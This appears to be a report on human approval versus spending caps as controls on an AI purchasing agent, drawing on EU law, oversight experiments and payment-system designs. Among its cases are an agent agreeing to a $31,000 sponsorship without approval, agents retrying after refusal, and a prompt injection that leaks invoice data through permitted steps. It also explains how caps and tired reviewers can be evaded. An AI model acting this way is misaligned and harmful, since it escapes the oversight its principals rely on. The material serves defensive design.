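The duty does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duty will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, biometrics and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that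 fall under EU safety law.

An agent that orders office supplies or machine parts is probably outside these categories. If the same company used AI to rank job applicants, that system would probably be high-risk, and a cap could not replace human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output in a particular case and to stop it safely. A cap of 50 rejections a month would limit how many people the system could treat unfairly, but it would not enable anyone to reverse a rejection.

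Article 14 leaves room to replace one form of human control with another. Being able to reverse a decision or stop a system is different from having to approve every action beforehand, so a company could let a high-risk system act while a trained person watches and intervenes, as long as the oversight is effective. But if harm follows within seconds, or nobody can undo it, a person who can only intervene afterwards is a poor substitute for one who approves first.

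For an untested mechanism, the most important word is "effectively." A reviewer who can override the system but almost never notices its errors could hardly be said to oversee it effectively, despite having formal power over it. The paragraph sets no minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch, however, so a company and a regulator could disagree about how much evidence is enough.

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act prescribes an approval step for remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces on camera footage against a database. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. A stadium operator that uses such software to spot banned visitors could add a limit of five removals a night, but could not replace the two checks with that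 limit. It also could not drop one of the two people after showing that the other catches nearly every false match.

The exception in Article 14(5), which Mishcon de Reya reproduces in full, removes the two-person check for systems used in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers the check disproportionate. The article doesn't specify a replacement control for those cases. The general duty of human oversight still applies, because the two-person check is an addition to it. A police force under the exception may therefore drop the check without having to show that another control gives similar protection. This is a lower standard than that of PCI DSS, which requires a shop that can't encrypt a password to show that its alternative gives similar protection.

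The AI Act also provides a way to gather the missing evidence. The amending regulation requires national authorities to have at least one AI regulatory sandbox running by 2 August 2027. A sandbox is a supervised setting where a developer can test a new system for a limited time before putting it on the market. The developer and the authorities agree on a plan, which can include tests under real conditions, and "appropriate safeguards" must be in place.

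A developer could use a sandbox to measure how many errors human overseers catch. A cap on the number of real cases would be a natural safeguard during such a trial, although the provision doesn't mention one. The trial would resemble the nuclear practice of starting a plant so that operators can test a pump that needs steam. It would also end, whereas the purchasing company's cap would continue indefinitely.

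### The White House accord

In September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), though Trump called its standards "morally binding" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). It covers companies that train and deploy the most capable models, so it places no duty on a business that only uses a purchasing agent.

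Under the commitments quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, each company will have internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment and to prevent the models from breaking into technical systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator will each check that the controls are "operating as intended". A committee of independent directors will receive reports from both and make sure the company fixes any problems.

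Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies have since agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026. They are to have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" in place by 31 January 2027, and they aim to have the board committees meet by the same date.

None of the four commitments covers replacing one control with another. If an internal team found that an approval step didn't work, the company would have to remedy the problem, but the commitment leaves unclear whether adding a cap would count as a remedy.

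Checking that controls operate as intended would not show whether one can replace another either. An auditor could test a spending cap with 100 orders above its limit, see all of them refused, and correctly report that the cap operates as intended. The cap could still be a bad replacement for human approval, because the harm the approver was there to stop might come from orders below the limit. To find that out, the auditor would also have to ask what the original control was for and compare the two controls, as an assessor does under PCI DSS.

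The minimum standards due in January could require that comparison. But as Kumari points out in *US AI accord*, the accord names no common auditor or single testing method. Although the signatories have agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, each could still set its own conditions for replacing a control. A cap that one company accepts in place of human approval might be inadequate at another.

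## What does human approval contribute, and how often does it catch errors?

To judge whether a cap is an adequate replacement, the purchasing company has to know what its approval step does and how well its managers carry it out. Tracing a single order shows where the step can fail.

### One order, from request to payment

Suppose the agent wants to buy 40 bearings for $9,200 from a supplier the company has never used. The payment system first has to recognise that this order needs approval. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Narasimha, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for agents that manage computer infrastructure, in which software between the agent and its tools allows harmless requests, refuses forbidden ones and holds others for a person. This stage fails when a bad order never reaches the manager. If the system holds only orders above $5,000, two orders of $4,600 will go straight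 through. Amazon Web Services' guidance, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, advises companies to sort requests by fixed rules, because a malicious document could lead a language model to rate a dangerous request as safe.

The manager then sees the order and some context. Narasimha's design shows who asked for the action, why, its exact details and a preview of its effect. By contrast, most approval prompts in commercial agents show only a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

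Even a full description of one request can leave out what makes it harmful. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so a person who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it. Similarly, the bearings might be a sensible purchase if the agent hadn't already ordered them yesterday.

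Some managers will then approve the request without reading it, and others will read it carefully but not know what a bearing should cost. Even a correct refusal may not be final. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that agents look for another route after a person denies a request. The agent might propose the same bearings from another unknown supplier an hour later.

An approval should cover only the order that the manager saw. Narasimha ties it to a hash of the request, a short code that changes if any of the details used to compute it change. If the agent raised the quantity from 40 to 400 after approval, the code would no longer match and the payment system would refuse the order. But the hash protects only the details that go into it, so if it includes the supplier's name but not the bank account, somebody could still redirect the money.

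Unanswered requests and unused approvals should both expire. When nobody answers a request in time, AWS recommends passing it to another reviewer or falling back to a safe outcome, usually blocking the action. If unanswered orders go through by default, nobody reviews them while the manager is on holiday. Approvals need an end date because a price the manager accepted in March may be a bad one by September.

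### What approval does besides stopping errors

A manager who approves an order also judges whether the company should want it. Written rules can forbid values known to be bad, but they can't determine whether a permitted action is wise, as Narasimha notes. People also change their minds about what they want. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology firm use a web-browsing agent. Several revised their goals after seeing partial results. One, who had asked for every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, noticed that the agent had found only five of the six and decided five was enough.

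Approval can also supply authority. If only a manager can authorize spending above $5,000, the manager's approval commits the company to the purchase even if the manager doesn't check for mistakes.

Human approval can also establish accountability. AWS advises companies to log who reviewed each request, when, and what they decided. Managers have a reason to read an order if they may have to explain their approval later. If they have only ten seconds per order, though, the log is mostly useful for assigning blame.

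The wait for approval has some value of its own. While the order for bearings is in the queue, the company can cancel it at no cost. If the storekeeper finds a box of the same bearings before the manager reviews the order, the delay has prevented an unnecessary purchase.

A substitute has to provide whichever of these the company was relying on.

| What the approval step was for | What a substitute would need |
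|---|---|
| Stopping errors | Another check that finds the same kinds of bad order |
| Judgement about purpose | A person who knows what the company is trying to achieve |
| Authority | A standing decision by an authorised manager about what the agent may buy |
| Accountability | A named person who answers for the agent's orders |
| Delay | A fixed waiting period before the order becomes binding |

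A spending cap that the right manager has signed can supply the authority. It doesn't supply anything else in the table.

### Measured catch rates

The largest recent test involved Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on code in a test environment, where Claude Code asked them to approve its commands. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command.

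Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more approval prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but people who click quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, which may account for some of the drop. The testers weren't risking their own code, which may have made them less careful than a real owner. Anthropic published the result to support its decision to replace most of these prompts with an automated check.

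Hossain and colleagues found higher catch rates under easier conditions. They asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each about an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Volunteers who saw a conventional one-step prompt refused 45% of the bad requests. Those who also saw the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's steps refused 67.5%. Those who saw the same facts in a summary that stated the combined effect of the steps in plain words refused 75.8%. The difference between the log and the summary could be due to chance, but there is firmer evidence that reviewers do better when they have the relevant facts. Refusals of legitimate requests also rose, from 8% with the conventional prompt to 14% with the summary.

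*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes another experiment, in which 36 programmers worked on tasks with a coding agent. Some of the agent's code passed the automatic checks but broke a written requirement, and no warning pointed to these faults. The programmers found and fixed 28 of the 71 faults, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. The purchasing company therefore can't learn much by asking its managers whether they review orders properly.

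A persuasive account of the agent's work can make human approval less reliable. In a second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 12 people judged answers that a web agent had already produced. They recognised between 39% and 65% of the wrong answers, depending on the display, and did worst with a flowchart of the agent's steps. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable. In a third study, a new display helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully change their accuracy, and those who missed an error were more confident than before. The purchasing agent's fluent justifications could have a similar effect on managers.

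| Experiment | What reviewers had to catch | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1,053 testers | One dangerous command in a coding session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, 20 people per display | Forbidden requests, half of all those shown | 45% to 75.8% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, 36 programmers | Code faults that passed automatic checks | 39% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 12 people | Wrong answers from a web agent | 39% to 65% |

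None of these groups reached the 80% that the report's first example assumed for the company's managers. The rates come from different tasks, so averaging them would be meaningless. Most research on human oversight either uses artificial tasks or is largely conceptual, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), and no experiment in the table tested managers spending their own company's money. Still, bad requests are much rarer at work than in an experiment where half the requests are bad, and people who rarely see bad requests have less reason to look for them. The company should plan for a catch rate well below 80% until it has its own results.

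### What a high approval rate shows

Companies usually know how often reviewers approve, because their software records it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a 93% approval rate for permission prompts in Claude Code, and by August 2026 Anthropic was reporting 97%. The company treats the high rate as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

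The rate alone can't show that. Suppose managers approve 970 of 1,000 orders. If 30 orders were bad and managers refused exactly those, their review was perfect. If 300 were bad and managers caught 30, they missed nine in ten. In general,

approval rate = 1 − *bc* − (1 − *b*)*f*

where *b* is the share of requests that are bad, *c* is the catch rate and *f* is the share of good requests that reviewers wrongly refuse. The approval rate is one known number and the equation has three unknowns. A low approval rate is no more reassuring. With the conventional prompt, the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment approved only 73% of all requests, yet they let through more than half of the bad ones.

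A rising approval rate is just as hard to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code for public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from reviewers' earliest reviews to their latest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

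Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this pattern best, because reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely as before. But better code would also draw fewer comments, since reviewers use comments to report problems. The developers updated the agents during the study, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, so they couldn't rule out that the rising approval was justified.

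Other evidence suggests that many people approve without reading. Only 3 of the 16 participants in the user study in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used the "Always Allow" button just to get rid of them. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), user review contributed to the incidents in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 reports, users had let the agent's actions through automatically, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

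Past approvals are a poor guide to what people want. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving. If a company's purchasing software stopped requiring approval for any supplier that managers had approved ten times, ten careless approvals would permanently exempt a supplier from review.

### How many orders a manager can read

Some review is poor because reviewers don't have enough time. If the agent sends 30 orders an hour and a proper check takes three minutes, each hour of orders takes 90 minutes to review, so one manager can't keep up even by doing nothing else.

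If the agent sends 300 orders a day and one manager has two hours a day to review them, each order gets 24 seconds. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the median decision took 16 seconds with the conventional prompt, 23 seconds with a prompt that added the exact details of the action, 33 seconds with the summary of consequences and 39 seconds with the full log. The manager would have time only for the first two prompts, with which people missed 55% and 43% of the bad requests. Checks that require investigation take much longer. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study, people spent about five to nine minutes on each wrong answer, depending on the display. At five minutes per order, the manager could review 24 orders a day.

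The company can add reviewers, send them fewer orders or accept less reading per order. If it does nothing, reviewers will spend less time reading each order or a queue will build up. In Yu and colleagues' study, code reviewers' median response time rose from 3.9 hours in their earlier reviews to 13.5 hours in their later ones. Reviewers can also be overloaded at peak times even if their average load is manageable. A manager who can handle 100 orders spread over a day may approve most of them with little scrutiny if they all arrive at 4:30 p.m.

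Sending a tired reviewer more requests can reduce safety. Turan (2026) simulated this in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, using 125 possible actions by a coding agent. The simulated reviewer caught every dangerous action up to a set number of reviews, called the capacity. After that, the catch rate fell by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 50 reviews, 39% of dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw every action, compared with 22% when the reviewer saw only the riskiest 72% of actions. The 22% includes dangerous actions that went ahead without review.

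An attacker can exploit the same fatigue by sending many harmless requests to wear the reviewer down before sending the harmful one. Turan says these results follow from the assumed decline in attention, which nobody has yet fitted to data from real reviewers of agent actions. The results show that an overloaded approval step can do more harm than good, but they don't establish the load at which this happens for any particular manager.

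AWS recommends saving human attention for high-risk requests, so the company could send managers only orders above $1,000. The catch rate would then apply only to those orders. If they include 60% of all bad orders and managers stop 75% of the bad orders they see, approval stops 45% of bad orders overall, and the company needs another control for the other 55%.

### Testing managers with fake orders

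The company can measure how often its managers catch bad orders by putting known-bad orders into their queue. It must make sure that a fake order does no harm if somebody approves it. In its test, Anthropic changed only the text on the testers' screens, so approving the dangerous command never ran it. The purchasing company could give each fake order a hidden mark that stops the payment system from sending it to a supplier. An engineer should test that mark before the first fake order goes out.

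The earlier arithmetic on clean test runs shows how many fake orders the company needs. It should spread them across the day, because testing only at 9 a.m. would miss the kind of decline that Anthropic found in long sessions. It should also count how many good orders managers refuse, because a manager who refuses everything has a catch rate of 100% but also blocks every good order.

Reading time helps explain the result. It should include only the time an order is open on the manager's screen, not its time in the queue. Very short times are the most informative, since nobody can compare a quotation with past prices in three seconds. Long times are less informative because the manager may have been on the telephone. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, programmers averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but some of the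 extra time presumably went into fixing the fault.

The override rate is the share of real orders that managers refuse or change. Together with the catch rate, it gives a rough estimate of how many bad orders the agent produces. Suppose managers correctly refuse two real orders in a month. If they catch 80% of fake orders, there were probably two or three bad orders and at most one got through. If they catch only 10%, there were probably about 20 bad orders and the company paid for about 18 of them. The override rate alone can't distinguish these cases. The estimate works only if the fake orders are about as hard to spot as the real bad ones.

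Testing also changes the people being tested. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, some tasks contained an obvious failure. Programmers caught 12 of 24 hidden faults in the task immediately after such a failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that alertness fades quickly. A week of intensive testing may overstate managers' usual performance because it keeps them alert. Sending a few fake orders every week, indefinitely, would give a fairer measure and might also keep managers alert, though the catch rate would then depend on the company continuing to send them.

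### Harms that nobody anticipated

Human approval performs poorly in the experiments, but they measure only harms that a researcher thought of in advance. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take or every way it might fail. A human reviewer can object to an action even if no written rule forbids it. Suppose the agent orders a two-year supply of filters from an approved supplier at a good price, but the manager knows that the workshop that uses them will close in March. The order passes all the company's written checks, but the manager can still refuse it.

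*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) similarly argues that a person who sees what the agent has done so far can exercise judgement that "no policy function can replicate". It adds that a fleet of agents produces more requests than people can meaningfully review, and recommends asking for approval selectively, with the relevant history on the screen. Despite its test results, Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

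Fake orders can't fully measure this ability, because whoever writes one has already imagined the harm. The company could measure it better by asking people outside the purchasing department to invent orders that break no rule but that the company would regret. It shouldn't assume that managers who miss obvious duplicates will notice subtler problems.

People seem to engage more when the decision is about the purpose of the work. Claude Code users reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. Many of those rejections probably reflect a preference and prevent no harm, but they show that the same users don't approve everything by reflex. The purchasing company could ask a manager to approve a weekly buying plan instead of 300 orders a day. The manager could then catch the two-year supply of filters in Monday's plan, but would not see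 an order placed with an invented supplier on Thursday.

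## What does a spending or action cap prevent, and what does it leave open?

A cap in the payment system applies to every order, including those that no manager sees. How much it protects the company depends on how the system counts spending and how much harm the agent can do without spending.

### How a payment system enforces a cap

Suppose the agent may spend $10,000 a month. It has spent $6,200 so far and has another $1,500 order awaiting payment when it asks to place an order for $2,000. A system that enforces the cap works through four steps:

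1. It identifies the agent, so that it charges the right allowance.
2. It adds the request to the amount spent and the amount reserved, meaning money set aside for orders it has allowed but not yet paid. Here the total is $6,200 + $1,500 + $2,000 = $9,700.
3. It refuses the request if the total exceeds the limit. This one passes, but a further order for $400 would bring the total to $10,100 and fail.
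4. It reserves the $2,000, releases the order, and records the money as spent once the payment goes through. If the supplier charges only $1,900, the other $100 goes back into the allowance.

*Provable Compliance* (2026) describes a similar sequence for a procurement agent with limits of $5,000 per payment and $25,000 a month. For a $3,800 payment, the system checks the exact transaction, reserves capacity for it and issues a single-use authorization, so the agent can't use the same authorization to pay twice.

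A system that releases reservations too early can let the agent spend the same allowance twice. *AESP* (2026), a design for agents that make digital payments, keeps the reservation after a signed payment has left the system, because the agent could still send the payment. In *Agent libOS* (2026), software for running AI agents, an action with an unclear outcome counts as having used the maximum amount it could, unless a better measurement is available. Both rules waste some of the allowance to keep the limit reliable.

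Amazon Web Services offers session budgets of this kind in AgentCore payments, which it announced on 7 May 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Bedrock Launches AI Agent Payment Capabilities With Coinbase, Stripe*. A developer opens a payment session with an expiry time and, optionally, a budget. AWS's *Create a payment session* gives the example of $100 for 60 minutes. When the session expires or the agent reaches the budget, the service denies further payments. If the service deducts a payment but then fails to sign it, AWS doesn't count that payment against the budget.

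A session is meant for a single interaction with an agent, according to AWS's *Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments*. The budget therefore limits spending per interaction, not per month. If a developer's software opened a new session with a $100 budget every hour, the agent could spend $2,400 a day without exceeding any session's budget. The purchasing company would need a separate limit on total spending.

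### How spending can exceed the cap

A system can do the arithmetic correctly and still let an agent overspend if two requests arrive at once. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed incidents in which AI agents ran up unexpected language model bills, including one that cost a user about $2,150. Khan looked for projects with such problems, so the collection can't show how common they are.

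In 11 cases in the wider catalogue, some of which may overlap with those already mentioned, the problem arose when an agent gave work to several sub-agents that shared a budget. Khan reproduced this with three sub-agents running at the same time. Each model call cost 23 units, and the shared cap was 60. Every sub-agent checked the budget before any had recorded its spending, so all three checks passed and the sub-agents spent 69 units in total.

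The remedy is to check requests against the budget one at a time, reserving each request's estimated cost before checking the next. Khan used an estimate of 31 units per call, deliberately higher than the real cost.

| How the sub-agents used the budget | Cap | Calls allowed | Amount spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All checked a shared budget at once | 60 | 3 | 69 |
| One checked at a time and reserved 31 | 60 | 1 | 23 |
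| Each had a third of the budget | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Each had a third of the budget | 100 | 3 | 69 |

The first arrangement exceeded the cap in all 30 trials, and the others never did. The trials were nearly identical by design, so they demonstrate the mechanism but don't measure how often it would occur in practice. They also show that a reliable cap can block calls that would have stayed within it. Two calls would have fitted within 60 units, but the cautious estimate left room for only one. Similarly, a purchasing system that reserves too much for delivery charges would refuse orders the company could afford.

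Counting after the event fails to enforce a cap even with a single agent. Khan tested five existing arrangements on an agent whose task made it retry repeatedly, with a cap of 2,000 units. Three limited the number of steps or turns, and two checked costs already incurred. The agent exceeded the cap in every run under all five. Reserving the cost beforehand prevented overspending, and in single-agent tests a four-line counter was as effective at this as Khan's specialised software.

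Late billing data cause the same problem on a larger scale. If the agent can spend $20 a minute and the figures are six hours old, it can spend another $7,200 after reaching its limit. In general, the excess can be as large as the spending rate multiplied by the delay.

A hard cap blocks the next order once the agent reaches the limit. An alert only notifies someone that the agent has reached a threshold, so the agent can keep ordering until that person notices and acts. Companies sometimes call both a "budget", so the purchasing company should check which one its payment system provides.

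On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, sent millions of unintended orders to the market in about 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute. At that rate, if a person had taken five minutes to respond to an alert, the firm would have lost another $50 million in that time.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had adopted a rule against this danger in 2010. The market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits before those orders reach the market. Brokers must also block orders that appear to be duplicates or to have an erroneous price or size. In its 2013 order against Knight, the SEC found that the firm lacked adequate controls to do this. Even an immediate warning to staff after the trades would not satisfy the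 rule.

### What different caps limit

A monthly spending limit is only one kind of cap. *APort Vault* (2026), a test of payment controls for AI agents, uses five levels of permission. At the loosest level, the agent may pay up to $50,000 to anyone. The middle levels combine lower limits with a short list of approved recipients, and some add a daily limit. At the strictest level, the agent may not make payments.

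The purchasing company could choose among these limits:

| What the cap limits | Example | What it stops | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount per action | $5,000 an order | A single huge order | Any number of $4,900 orders |
| Amount per period | $10,000 a month | Spending beyond the monthly total | One bad order that uses the whole allowance |
| Number of actions | 20 orders a month | A flood of tiny orders | Twenty huge orders |
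| Rate | Two orders an hour | A fast runaway loop | A slow, steady loss |
| Recipient | Approved suppliers only | Payments to invented suppliers | Duplicates and inflated prices from real ones |
| Type of action | Purchases but no leases | Every lease | Any bad purchase |

Most companies will need several caps. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may spend up to $100 per purchase without approval and $250 a day in total. If it makes three $90 purchases in one day, each is within the first limit, but the $270 total exceeds the second. A system that checks each purchase on its own will miss the violation, however accurate each check is.

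*SoK* (2026), a review of payments between agents on blockchains, warns that limits on single transactions miss spending built up through repetition, splitting or timing. An agent can build up such spending during an ordinary day's shopping without intending to evade the limit, but an attacker who gains control of the agent could also split payments deliberately.

The system can also check the right total too early. Kurady and colleagues describe an insurance process in which any case with more than $250,000 of past losses must go to a manager. The first document shows $210,000, so the case passes. A later document adds $75,000, but the system doesn't repeat the check, and the insurer issues an automatic quote to a customer with $285,000 of losses. The same error could occur with a purchase order if the system checked a $4,800 price against a $5,000 limit and the supplier then added $600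 for freight. The check has to cover the final amount the company commits to pay.

The effect of a monthly cap also depends on how the month is defined. If the allowance renews on the first, the agent can spend $10,000 on 31 October and another $10,000 on 1 November. A rolling limit, which counts spending over the previous 30 days at every request, would block the second $10,000. *AESP* uses rolling daily, weekly and monthly totals, probably for this or a similar reason, and counts outstanding reservations toward them.

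A looser spending policy can also override a stricter one. Under *AESP*, an agent with several spending policies may act if any one of them permits the action. This lets a company give an agent separate allowances for separate suppliers. But if the company adds a $1,000 limit for all orders and forgets to remove an older $5,000 policy, a $4,000 order still goes through.

### The most an agent can spend

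If the cap is hard and every payment passes through it, the company can calculate the worst case. Within one period, the system refuses anything that would take the agent's spending above the cap. The company can't lose more on those payments than it paid, so its loss in that period is at most the cap. The allowance then renews, and any other agent with its own cap has a separate allowance. Therefore

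maximum loss = *C* × *T* × *N*

where *C* is the cap per period, *T* is the number of periods in which the agents run before somebody stops them, and *N* is the number of agents with separate caps. A part of a period counts as a whole one if the agent can spend the full allowance in it.

Four purchasing agents, each with a cap of $10,000 a month, could waste up to $120,000 in three months. If they shared one $10,000 monthly cap, the limit would be $30,000. Companies can easily overlook how many agents have their own cap, because someone who copies an agent to handle a second warehouse may copy its cap too.

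If the billing data are late, the agent can spend more than the nominal cap, and *C* has to include the excess. With the six-hour delay in the earlier example, each agent could spend $17,200 a month. The three-month limit for four agents would then be $206,400.

The cap does not shorten *T*, which depends on how soon someone discovers the problem. A bad $400 order is less likely to attract attention than a bad $10,000 order, so an agent that wastes its allowance in small amounts may run for longer and cost more in the end. Even with a tight cap, it is therefore worth having someone, such as an accountant, check a weekly sample of orders.

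A shorter cap period helps if someone discovers the problem quickly. A cap of $500 per working day allows about the same monthly spending as a cap of $10,000 a month. If the accountant stops the agent after three working days, the daily cap has limited the loss to $1,500, while the monthly cap might have let the agent spend the whole $10,000 on the first morning. If nobody checks for a month, the loss could be about $10,000 under either cap.

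The formula gives a ceiling on the money paid, but the likely loss may be much lower because the company can return or sell the goods from some bad orders.

### What a spending cap doesn't count

The formula covers only the unit that the cap counts. An agent that can't buy a $12,000 machine might lease it for $900 a month over two years. Each payment is well within the allowance, but the company is committed to paying $21,600. Banning leases would close this route, and counting the full value of every contract at signing would close several others, but someone has to think of such routes in advance.

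An agent can also commit a company to a deal without making a payment. In *An AI Agent Just Spent $31K Without Approval. Here’s What That Means*, the software vendor CommBox retells a case that it credits to the New York Times. A user asked an agent for help in getting a meeting at Davos, and the agent contacted people, negotiated on the user's behalf and agreed to a $31,000 sponsorship without approval. Despite the headline, the story describes an agreement rather than a payment. A cap on payments could have stopped the transfer, but it would not have stopped the agreement, which the user would still have had to honour, renegotiate or dispute.

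A company may be held to such promises. A tribunal held Air Canada liable for what its chatbot had told a customer, and Aldridge and Krawciw (2026) use the case in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* to argue for limits on what customer-facing agents may do. If the purchasing agent can email suppliers, the company should tell those suppliers in writing that only a numbered purchase order is binding. Better still, it could keep the agent from sending anything that looks like an acceptance.

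A spending cap doesn't stop an agent from disclosing data, because disclosure requires no payment. The agent could send a supplier the prices three competitors had offered, and the payment system would have no transaction to refuse. A cap on the number of emails wouldn't help much, because one email can contain all the prices.

A series of permitted steps can also leak information, as with the invoice rows sent to the auditor. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) argues that existing permission systems can't detect such a sequence because they check each request separately. Tallam proposes making permissions depend on what the agent has already done. For instance, an agent that had read confidential quotations could lose the right to send messages outside the company for the rest of the session. This restriction controls information,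 which no change to the spending cap would do.

Capping deletions raises a similar difficulty. If the company allows the agent ten deletions a day, one might remove a mistyped order and another the entire supplier database. A cap on the number of actions is useful only when the actions are roughly equal in size. It would be safer to remove the agent's permission to delete, or to keep deleted records for 30 days so that someone can restore them.

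Finally, a cap on the company's spending doesn't limit what other people lose. If the agent orders the wrong brake pads for a delivery van, it might spend only $60 and cause a road accident. Or it might order custom parts from a small workshop and cancel after the workshop has bought the steel. The company would lose little or nothing, even if the workshop nearly went out of business.

### Limits on size and limits on doubt

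A cap that counted the consequences of an action, and not just the payment, would narrow some of these gaps. Aldridge and Krawciw propose such a control, which they call bounded action authority, for agents that issue refunds, adjust credit limits or settle disputes. The institution gives each action a size, usually in money, and scores actions without a price, such as suspending an account or changing how data are shared, on a severity scale.

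The agent may act alone only on actions at or below a fixed size. Larger actions go to a person. A second ceiling applies to the total over a rolling period, because many small actions could otherwise do as much damage as one large one. If the agent exceeds the second ceiling, it may not act alone again until someone has reviewed the case. Aldridge and Krawciw want people outside the team that builds the agent to set both ceilings, and recommend lower ones for agents that act with less supervision.

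The severity scale extends the cap to harms that a payment limit misses, but the resulting limit is less reliable because severity scores are judgments, while an accountant can check dollar amounts. If a company scores a data disclosure at 5 and later learns that it exposed every customer's address, the recorded total will have stayed within the cap even though the actual harm exceeded it.

A company might instead use a confidence threshold, which lets the agent act when it is confident and stops it when it is unsure. Aldridge and Krawciw also recommend a threshold, based on signals inside the model because the confidence a model reports is unreliable. But they argue that neither control can replace the other. A threshold depends on how sure the model is, while an action ceiling limits the damage if the model is wrong.

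Suppose a manager writes "get the usual bearings for the new line", and the agent confidently takes this to mean a year's supply at $9,000. A confidence threshold would let the order through, but a $1,000 ceiling would stop it. If the agent is instead unsure which of two filters fits a machine and orders one for $300, the ceiling would allow the order, and only the confidence threshold would stop it.

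The argument is based on reasoning and cases, and Aldridge and Krawciw ran no experiment on action ceilings. It is still convincing because the two controls respond to different facts about an order.

A cap on an agent's actions doesn't limit the loss from larger actions that a person approves, which matters a great deal when nobody has tested that person's review. In *Provable Authority* (2026), an agent with a $5,000 payment limit proposes paying $50,000 to a new vendor, and the request goes to a manager with the authority to approve it. Her approval covers only that payment and leaves the agent's own limits unchanged. But the maximum loss calculated from those limits doesn't include the $50,000, so if she approves carelessly, the company can lose ten times the agent's limit in one order.

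A cap with this exception therefore still depends on human approval for the most expensive orders. Until the purchasing company has tested its managers, it would do better to refuse orders above the cap, or to put a second hard limit on what managers can approve for the agent. With a second limit of $20,000 a month, for example, the company would pay at most $30,000 a month even if the managers approved everything, because the agent can spend only $10,000 on its own.

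## How can a cap and an approval step be compared in numbers?

A cap limits how much the purchasing agent can spend, while an approval step stops some share of its bad orders. To compare them, the company has to apply both to the same month of purchases. The dollar figures in this case are invented.

The agent makes 200 purchases a month, usually for about $100 each, so it normally spends about $20,000. This month two purchases are wrong, one for $200 and the other for $20,000. Without any controls, the company loses $20,200 if it recovers nothing.

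### Approval against a cap on each purchase

Suppose tests show that managers stop 80% of bad orders. The expected loss is then 20% of $20,200, or $4,040, although no month's actual loss will equal that amount. If the managers' two decisions are independent, the company has a 64% chance of losing nothing, a 16% chance of losing only $200, and a 20% chance of losing $20,000 or more.

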